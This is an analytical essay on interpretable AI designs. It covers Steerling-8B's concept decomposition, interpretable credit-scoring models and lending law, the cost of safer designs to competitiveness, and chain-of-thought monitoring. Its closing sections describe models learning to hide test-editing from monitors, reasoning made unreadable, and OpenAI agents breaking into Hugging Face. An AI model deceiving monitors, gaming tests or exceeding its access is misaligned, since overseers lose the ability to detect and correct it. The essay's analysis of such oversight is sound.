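| Whole hidden state | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

The contributions add up to the full score. If an engineer deletes "investing" and changes nothing else, the score falls by exactly 4. If the output layer squared its total, the score would be 30.25, and there would be no single correct way to divide it among the parts. Ordinary models have this problem, so tools such as SHAP can only estimate the contributions. The exactness applies to scores but not to probabilities, because the model turns scores into probabilities by comparing all the tokens with one another, and that step is not linear.

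Guide Labs trained the model to route its predictions through the concepts. It penalised the model for missing labelled concepts and for letting discovered concepts duplicate known ones. It also blanked out part of the residual at random to keep the model from relying on it. In the final stage of training, it limited each position to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, so an auditor has at most 160 to inspect there.

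### What the scaling study measured

Guide Labs claims that concepts impose "a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that compounds with scale". If that is right, even a frontier developer could accept that offset.

The evidence comes from four kinds of small model. Two are ordinary models that predict the next token, with and without the concept module. The other two are diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks and are the type used for Steerling-8B, again with and without it. For each kind, Guide Labs chose four compute budgets, trained several sizes of model at each, and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. It then fitted a curve of the form

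lowest loss = a × C<sup>α</sup>

where C is the amount of compute and the exponent α, which is negative, sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. A second type of fit includes a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

| Kind of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts | Floor without concepts | Floor with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
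| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

The difference between the exponents compounds as compute grows, in favour of the concept models, so these figures don't show a fixed offset in loss. Under the fitted curves, 1,000 times more compute cuts the loss of diffusion models by 39% with concepts and 31% without. The concept models also have lower loss floors. Taken literally, the fits imply that a restricted model will eventually predict text better than an unrestricted one, which is hard to believe.

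Guide Labs has a sensible explanation for the steeper curves. The list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, which makes concept models appear to improve faster than they do. But if this effect dominates the results, we can't tell from the study whether the long-run penalty is fixed or slowly grows. The module's share will also keep shrinking only if the list stays short, and Guide Labs hopes to extend it to millions of concepts.

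The study also covers a narrow range of compute. The paper describes this range as three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3.09 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of about 50. No single kind of model spans more than a factor of 31.

Steerling-8B is the only check on the curves at a larger scale. It used about 250 times as much compute as the largest run in the study. The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Roughly speaking, the model gave the correct token 10% less probability than predicted. The fit without a floor predicted about 2.25, which was much further off. An error of 0.11 is reasonable for such a large extrapolation, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the error would grow at an even larger scale.

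This check also doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. To measure that at this size, Guide Labs would have needed a second model with the same design, data and compute but no concept module. It compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models instead. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, against 48.2% for Meta's LLaMA 2 7B and 60.0% for Meta's LLaMA 3 8B. Guide Labs says that all the models it compared used between 2 and 16 times more compute than Steerling-8B. Without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, LLaMA 2 would be slightly ahead of Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's score on that test had risen from 14% to 44% after a final stage of training with extra mathematical text.

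Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses are unrelated to concepts. Guide Labs hid too much of the text from the model late in training, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the final stage reversed the drop. A better-run project might have produced a stronger model with the same concept module. The results make a penalty anywhere near 100-fold very unlikely, since a model with such a penalty could not have performed comparably to LLaMA 2 on less compute. But they are too weak to show that the penalty is negligible, or that it would stay small in a frontier model.

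### What an exact contribution explains

Steerling-8B's guarantee is mostly arithmetic. The three parts always add up to the original hidden state because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. They would still add up exactly if every concept vector were replaced with random numbers, so the exact sum is no evidence that the concept labeled "investing" has anything to do with investing. Guide Labs has to rely on measurements to show that.

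Some of these results are encouraging. The model detects known concepts in new text well, scoring 96.2% on a standard measure where guessing would score 50%. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. In a small study, human raters gave the software's names for concepts 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people 3.50. The raters were less sure about the lists of typical words behind the concepts, and judged a list to form a recognisable concept in only 55% of responses.

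Guide Labs also reports that 87.6% of the contributions to the scores come from concepts and the rest from the residual. This figure ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the known concepts added 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtracted 10 and the residual added 1, concepts would account for 95% of the contributions even though the net change equaled the residual's contribution. Nothing in the paper suggests that such cancellation is common, but the percentage doesn't rule it out.

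The residual is an escape hatch like Rust's unsafe blocks, but it can affect every score the model produces, while unsafe blocks are confined to a few marked places in the code. According to Guide Labs, removing the residual from the finished model makes little difference on several benchmarks. But smaller models trained without one lost enough capability that the company decided to keep it.

The 87.6% also combines named and unnamed concepts, and there are three unnamed concepts for every named one. An auditor who learns that discovered concept 7,041 added exactly 1 to a score knows how much it mattered but not what it means. The auditor would have to collect examples and guess, which is after-the-fact interpretation again.

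Concept names can also mislead because of concept leakage, where a concept's activation carries information beyond what its name describes. In an example from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the concept "sports" also encodes gender. Suppose an employer uses such a model to rank job applicants, and an auditor checks whether gender affects the ranking. The report might show an exact contribution from "sports" and none from "gender", and the auditor would wrongly conclude that gender had no effect.

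Leakage is hard to prevent because it helps the model predict text. During most of training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels, which carry no extra information. It phased this out in the final stage because the finished model has to work without labels. None of the paper's four main interpretability measures tests directly for leakage. One checks whether known and discovered concepts overlap, but a known concept could pass that check and still carry more information than its name suggests.

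If the concepts work as their names suggest, changing one should change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers. After the main stage of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. When steering worked, it often made the writing worse. On a combined measure of whether the concept appeared and how well the text read, steering scored 1.02 out of 2, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Extra training aimed at this weakness raised the steering score to 1.15. An engineer could always calculate exactly how much a concept contributed to an output score, but this did not give them reliable control over the text.

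The model links its outputs less firmly to training data than to concepts. Guide Labs advertises that users can trace an output to the training data that "drove" it. But the technical paper explains that the system only retrieves passages similar to the output, and that the company does not claim those passages influenced the output.

Even if every name were accurate, the breakdown would cover only the last step of the calculation. It can show that "investing" raised the score for "stocks", but not why "investing" was active, because that comes from an ordinary transformer as opaque as any other. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

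In one of the company's own examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises them to diversify. The leading concepts behind the answer are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These are reasonable descriptions of the answer's subject, but they don't explain why the model advised against the purchase. The list might have looked much the same if the model had told the user to buy.

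## Credit scoring, where simple models already compete

Lenders mostly make decisions from tables in which each row is an applicant and each column is a fact about them, such as the length of their credit history. People chose the columns and know what they mean, so a model can combine them directly, whereas a language model has to form its own concepts. Lenders have used interpretable models for decades, and American law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. Interpretable models should therefore have a better chance in lending than almost anywhere else.

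### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues against using black boxes where a mistake could badly harm someone. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The usual remedy is to build a second model that explains the first. Rudin replies that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

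An explanation that predicts a model's output well may still give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, secret software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

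COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

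Rudin's most important claim is that readable models often lose no accuracy on data of this kind, where the columns have clear meanings. She first noticed this while predicting failures in New York's power grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recalls that her black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the corrected models were much more accurate.

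That story is a good argument for using a readable model during development, but a weaker one for keeping it afterwards, because the corrected data would presumably have improved a black box too.

### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Rudin explains these results with the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film. If the best model has an error rate of 26% and we tolerate one extra percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of 27% or less. These models may use different columns and make different predictions for many individuals. When the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models.

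*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that finds short scoring systems in data. It produced two for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant. One gives points for an oval shape, while the other ignores shape and gives a point for being 45 or older. On new patients, the two systems had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

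Noise enlarges the set of models that predict about equally well. If two applicants have identical records but only one repays, no model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records. When there are many such cases, complicated patterns in the data are hard to distinguish from chance, so a model that looks for them gains little. Rudin told Scallan that she and her collaborators have since proved, under quite general conditions, that noise lets simple models match complex ones. This doesn't guarantee a good simple model for every problem, and her 2018 argument claimed only that one often exists.

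### A credit score worked by hand

Liu and colleagues also used loan data published by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, to build a seven-line score that estimates the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Suppose an applicant has an external risk estimate of 68, accounts that average 50 months old and balances equal to 30% of their credit limits. The applicant has paid on time on 90% of accounts, and another lender checked their credit record this month.

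| Condition | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate is 78 or less | +2 | +2 |
| External risk estimate is 70 or less | +2 | +2 |
| Accounts average 60 months or less on file | +2 | +2 |
| At most 85% of accounts have never been overdue | +2 | 0 |
| Months since the last credit check: 0 or less | +2 | +2 |
| Months since the last credit check: −8 or less, a code for missing data | −4 | 0 |
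| Balances are at most 37% of credit limits | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A score of 6 corresponds to a risk of 74.0%. The published conversion table closely follows the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.35 × (score − 3)</sup>)

so every two extra points roughly double the odds of default. If the applicant's accounts averaged 61 months instead of 50, the score would be 4 and the risk 58.6%. The risks are high because about half the borrowers in this dataset defaulted.

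Working through the score by hand also exposes two weaknesses. The first is that up to four points come from the external risk estimate, a summary calculated by someone else, so the applicant can see that it mattered but not why it was low. The second is in the line about credit checks. In FICO's data, −7 in that column means the applicant has had no checks, but because −7 is less than 0, they get the same two points as someone whose record a lender checked this month. An applicant with the missing-data code −8 meets both conditions and ends up four points lower, with about a quarter of the odds of default. An analyst who noticed this would want to know whether it reflects a real difference in risk or an accident of coding, but in a model with thousands of branches it could go unnoticed for years.

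### The FICO challenge

FICO released the data for a 2018 competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The data covered about 10,000 applications for loans secured on a home, with 23 columns. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes how one team ignored this instruction and submitted a fully interpretable model. The team was from Duke and included Rudin.

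The Duke model has two layers. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sorts the columns into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small additive model turns each group into a risk, and a second additive model combines the ten risks. A user can open any group and see its points.

The model also meets a requirement that lenders have, that a better record must never increase the estimated risk. For the external risk estimate, where higher is better, the model adds 0.782 points if the value is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 if the value is known. An applicant with a value of 33 gets 1.799 points, and one with 73 gets 0.269. Training can't make any of the first four numbers negative, so a higher value can never add points. Anyone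 can check this by looking at the signs of those numbers, much as a tool can check a decidable rule in a restricted language.

Chen and colleagues compared their model with others, including XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Some models used the original columns, and others used answers to yes-or-no questions the team had prepared, such as "below 64?"

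| Model | Accuracy and AUC, prepared questions | Accuracy and AUC, original columns |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | 73.8%, 0.806 | – |
| Single-layer additive model | 73.6%, 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | 73.1%, 0.801 | 69.9%, 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 73.2%, 0.800 | 70.9%, 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1%, 0.800 | 68.4%, 0.750 |

With the prepared questions, the five models are practically tied. Each test used about 1,000 applicants, so Duke's lead over XGBoost amounts to six more correct predictions, while the number Duke's model got right varied by about 20 from one test to the next.

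However, the baselines may have been weak. Boosted trees choose their own cut-offs, so supplying prepared ones shouldn't help much, yet doing so raised XGBoost's accuracy by more than two points. This suggests a specialist could have tuned XGBoost better on the original columns. Skeptric's blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* raises a similar doubt and adds that most of the research Rudin's group cites is its own.

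FICO judged the competition on more than accuracy. It announced winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and gave the top score to the team whose explanations were most useful to a data scientist and quickest to go through. Duke received a separate recognition award.

### Comparisons on other data

Broader studies mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real data and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on tables with more rows and columns, but their lead had narrowed over time.

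*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, however, that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data. An additive model that matches a neural network could therefore still perform worse than the best black box.

The largest recent test, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), does not measure that gap, because all 16 methods it compared on 216 real datasets were interpretable. The best methods for predicting quantities were Explainable Boosting Machines, which are additive models trained by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method led consistently, so a lender would have to try several on its own data. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

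Additive models are most likely to be less accurate than more complex models when the effect of one column depends on another, for example if high balances are dangerous only for people with short credit histories. Some newer versions allow a limited number of terms that each combine two columns, which a person can still plot.

For a typical loan dataset, then, using an interpretable model seems to lower accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points, and sometimes not at all. Even half a point could matter to a large lender, since it would change the outcome for 5,000 of every million applicants.

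### The duty to give reasons in America

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. Lenders can include the reasons in the notice of their decision or tell applicants how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must be the main factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The regulation's official interpretations give "age of automobile" as an example. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them.

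In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) document *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied the duty to explain adverse credit decisions to AI. It stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give accurate reasons for those decisions, and that not understanding their own model was no defence.

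The CFPB withdrew this circular and 66 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. The act and the regulation still require accurate reasons. A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a new circular from May 2026 with nearly the same number and content. The CFPB's summary of its recent actions doesn't mention a new circular, so the column may be describing the old one by mistake.

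The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* lists the changes that an April 2026 rule made to Regulation B. They don't affect the notices, but they remove the "effects test". Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that people had used this test to challenge policies that looked neutral but hurt a protected group more than others. A lender could defend such a policy only if it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet. The test therefore gave lenders a reason to look inside their models and search for alternatives, and removing it weakens that reason.

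### The duty to explain in Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for lenders to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Neither article requires a model that is interpretable by design.

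The transparency duty doesn't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, until 2 December 2027.

The status of the right to an explanation is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a later chapter, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the delayed part. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

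The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives Europeans some protection. Rudin complained in 2018 that the law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. In February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

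### How lenders comply

Lenders comply either by using simple models or by computing explanations afterwards for complex ones. They and their suppliers keep most models secret, so outsiders can't tell how many lenders use each method. Chen and colleagues describe the traditional approach as a handmade score divided into meaningful groups. FICO's score, for example, weights payment history at 35% and amounts owed at 30%. CU Times (2022) reported that a growing number of lenders were starting to use AI to evaluate applications.

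With a points score, a lender can calculate the reasons for a refusal directly. The official interpretations of Regulation B allow the lender to compare an applicant's result on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose those people average 1 point each for the external estimate, the age of their accounts and recent credit checks. The applicant in the worked example has 4, 2 and 2. The external estimate is furthest from the average, so it is the main reason for refusal, followed by the other two.

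A lender with a black-box model can use a tool such as SHAP to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the model puts the risk of default at 20% for everyone except applicants with both high balances and a short credit history, for whom it puts the risk at 60%. For each factor, SHAP averages the effect of adding it first and the effect of adding it second. Each factor adds nothing on its own and 40 points when the other is already present, so each gets 20 points. Both are real reasons for the refusal, but the applicant might conclude that paying off the balances would remove only half of the extra risk, when it would remove all of it.

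This would probably still satisfy the American rule, since the lender only has to name the main factors. The withdrawn circular did not forbid after-the-fact explanations, but an endnote warned that they are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which might not be possible for some models. Liput advises mortgage lenders to document how they turn a model's output into reasons so that reviewers can check the reasoning, and does not suggest choosing a simpler model.

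The law has therefore created a demand for explanations, but a firm can meet it without an interpretable model. Rudin proposes a stronger rule that would ban black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require firms that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Firms also have a commercial reason to prefer black boxes. COMPAS would be fairly easy to interpret if its owner published it, but then courts could use it without paying. The Duke team conceded in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that creating a fully interpretable model "is not usually desirable from a business perspective". But the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls interpretability a key factor in persuading people to use a model at all.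 A bank may want to understand the model it buys, while the seller wants to keep competitors from copying it.

### Images and language

The obvious objection to Rudin is that her best evidence comes from tables. A photograph has millions of pixels, none meaningful on its own, so nobody can write a seven-line score for recognising a bird. Rudin accepts that deep networks have large advantages on images, but argues that developers can still make them interpretable by building in the kind of reasoning people use to explain what they see.

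In her example, a network learns to recognise birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images:

1. During training, it selects typical parts for each species, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow.
2. Given a new photograph, it looks for areas that resemble those parts and scores each resemblance.
3. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and chooses the highest total.

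The networks use the comparisons to calculate their output, so the comparisons are not an explanation added afterward. Rudin reports that these networks were harder to train but roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

This is a partial answer because an ordinary deep network still processes the image before the comparisons begin. A user can see that the model matched one throat to another, but not whether it relied on colour, texture or lighting. Steerling-8B has the same limitation, since it shows which concepts contributed to a word but not why they were active.

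Rudin's example also doesn't cover language. The Skeptric post mentions a compromise in which a neural network extracts facts from text and a readable model makes the decision. A lender might use a language model to check whether a business plan mentions a signed contract, and award points if it does. The lender could easily check the score, but would have more trouble checking how the language model interpreted the plan. This could work for decisions that depend on a few facts, but a model can't write a business plan by adding up a short list of points.

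The Rashomon argument is weaker for language too. Complicated models gain little on loan data because the 23 columns contain limited information about who will repay. But language models have kept getting better at predicting text as developers have made them larger, so a developer who chooses a simpler one is more likely to lose quality that customers notice.

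## What competition does to a model that costs more

A developer who accepts a weaker model to understand it better has to sell that model against rivals who made no such sacrifice. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever a developer gives up in capability, money or time by choosing a safer design. This includes what a developer gives up for interpretability. A developer can avoid the tax by choosing a less safe design.

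Suppose two developers each sell $10 billion of AI services a year, and a safer design would make either one slightly less competitive. If only one adopts the design, $1 billion of its sales move to the other. If both adopt it, sales stay the same. Each firm therefore earns more by skipping the design, whatever the other does, unless the design is worth more than $1 billion to the firm. NVIDIA's use of SPARK seems to have been such an exception, with benefits to the company that outweighed any competitive disadvantage.

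OpenAI has similarly argued that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground, and it wants several labs to adopt the same rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news site's summary of a company post. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage. So a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay, but whether it would accept an interpretable design depends largely on how long the delay would be.

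### Turning a compute penalty into a delay

Suppose an interpretable design needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one to reach the same capability. A developer with as much compute as its rivals then gets a model no better than an ordinary one trained on 1/k of that amount. If the rivals' compute grows g-fold a year, they were using that smaller amount t years ago, where

g<sup>t</sup> = k, so t = ln k / ln g.

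Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a range of 4-fold to 6-fold. At 5-fold a year, a 25-fold compute penalty would put a model two years behind its rivals, because their compute grows 25-fold in that time.

| Compute penalty | Delay at 5-fold growth | At 4-fold | At 6-fold | At 2.5-fold |
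|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2-fold | 5 months | 6 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 7.5 years |

The last two rows cover the range that OpenAI's researchers reported for weight-sparse models. The first row is only an example of a small penalty, the kind that Guide Labs claims for Steerling-8B.

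Slower growth makes the delay longer, because rivals needed more time to build up their advantage. The 2.5-fold column uses Epoch AI's growth estimate for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, not for training compute. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of new chips for a while, for example if developers train for longer, but probably not forever. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop being worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not compensate with more chips, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a 100-fold penalty would mean a delay of 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

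A developer that was 2.9 years behind in December 2026 would be training with the compute its rivals used in early 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Few customers would choose its model for general work. A six-week delay would matter much less, and a developer could avoid it by spending 20% more on compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so an extra 20% is less than two months' growth.

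The formula leaves out several factors, some of which would shorten the delay and others lengthen it. Developers also find better algorithms, which produce more capability from each unit of compute. If these tripled the value of compute every year (my assumption) and worked equally well in the interpretable design, capability would grow as if compute were rising 15-fold a year, and the 100-fold penalty would delay that design by only 1.7 years. But an improvement that relies on dense networks might not work in a sparse one, and then the penalty would grow.

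The formula also covers only training. Each use of a weight-sparse model carries the same penalty, so an answer that costs a rival one cent to produce would cost between $1 and $10. Waiting three years doesn't remove that disadvantage, because the rival's costs fall too.

Finally, a small delay can grow, because a developer that is behind may earn less and so buy less compute for its next model. Suppose it starts with a 1.2-fold penalty, and its compute then grows 4-fold a year while its rivals' grows 5-fold. After three years the rivals have an effective advantage of 1.2 × (5/4)<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.3, and the delay has grown from six weeks to six months.

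### What frontier developers build instead

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish research on interpretability, but none appears to sell a model that is interpretable by design. Most of the research explains ordinary models after they are trained. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a short list of active features, which researchers then try to name. With this tool, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model in 2024.

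The survey by Barez and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the field divides its attention. The subsection on interpretability by design takes up about three of the main text's roughly 120 pages. One would expect a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to lean towards existing models, but three pages is still very little.

Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, thinks this is the wrong priority. He cites an experiment in which researchers randomised the last layer of an image-recognition network, and tools that highlight the parts of a picture the network relied on still produced plausible-looking explanations. He also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders with random features score as well as trained ones on several tests, and that training one twice from different starting points gives different features. These are serious objections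 to the tools, but they are not evidence that an interpretable design would do better at the frontier. Adebayo also runs a company, Guide Labs, that sells such a design.

OpenAI's researchers said weight-sparse models are unlikely to reach frontier capability because of their cost. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a broader reason in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that from about 2017 the company concentrated on a few research directions that improve reliably with more compute, because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the outcome. He compares studying a trained network to neuroscience, which can discover small mechanisms without fully describing the whole. The essay does not discuss interpretable designs, but a company with this strategy has little reason to adopt one until somebody shows that it scales. The other developers' reasons are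 less clear.

### Readable reasoning as a restriction

Several developers have nevertheless kept something close to a restriction. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to produce a token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around this limit by writing notes to themselves. The model works out one step, writes down the result and reads it back before going on to the next. These notes are its chain of thought, and a person or another model can check them for signs of misbehaviour.

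This kind of monitoring depends on two limits. First, the model has to write out long reasoning as text, because it has no other way to carry it forward. Second, the developer rewards the model for its final answer and neither rewards nor punishes the reasoning it writes on the way. If training punishes a model for writing that it will edit a failing test to make its program pass, the model may learn to edit the test without saying so. The joint statement *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that unsupervised reasoning may reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

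Someone who knows a model's architecture can check the first limit, but the limit guarantees only that the text exists. The notes are an incomplete record of what happens inside the network, and nothing ensures that they are accurate.

Developers accepted these limits when they gave up very little by doing so. Written reasoning produced most of the recent gains in capability that Hashim describes, so at first the readable design was also the most capable one. Customers did not ask for a readable design. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the reasoning to look presentable. He says it also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the hidden text.

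The developer benefited most from readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone, and Hashim reports that this monitoring helped the company catch misbehaviour while training a new model. In 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and many people argued that the company could have stopped them much sooner by monitoring their reasoning more closely. A developer that has to deal with such incidents has its own reason to want readable reasoning.

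The 2025 statement, whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the opportunity fragile and urged developers to study how to preserve it. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, repeated the warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that companies publish standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing, and treats the chain of thought as one layer of protection among several. A speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, was glad that all three companies had begun to discuss the subject in the reports they release with new models.

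### The pressure to reason without words

Text limits how much information a model can pass from one step of its reasoning to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a model's hidden state may contain thousands of numbers. A model that could pass those numbers on directly would lose much less information. Researchers call this kind of unreadable reasoning neuralese.

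Letting a model pass its full internal state from one token to the next would also remove the limit on how far it can reason without writing anything. Suppose each token takes 100 consecutive steps of calculation. An ordinary model has to compress its progress into a readable token every 100 steps. A model that passed on its full internal state 1,000 times instead could carry out 100,000 steps without producing anything a monitor could read.

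In September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with a technique that goes a small way in this direction. Hashim explains that the technique, called recurrent depth, runs some of the model's layers more than once so that the model can do more of its reasoning before it has to write. This gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

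Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. If he is right, Astra can do at most about 200 steps where GPT-4 did 100, and it still has to write down most long reasoning. But OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its architecture, so outsiders have trouble checking the comparison. Some critics also objected to even a small step in this direction, because they wanted a norm that developers never trade monitorability for performance.

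Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 statement. Pachocki's support for readable reasoning is probably sincere, but the case shows how little a voluntary statement binds a company once a less readable design offers better performance for the same money. If recurrence were worth 50% more compute (an invented figure), the formula above implies that a rival that refused to use it would fall three months behind.

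OpenAI's public assessments have become gloomier over the year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring, since a model that can't control what it writes will find it harder to deceive a monitor. In September, Pachocki called monitoring the chain of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking alignment, but said that its ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

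- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they meant to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

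The third cause is awkward because it comes from ordinary progress. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that predict text better can solve more problems without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes add to the effect. Later training can give models more control over what they write. These are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that scaling will make models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction.

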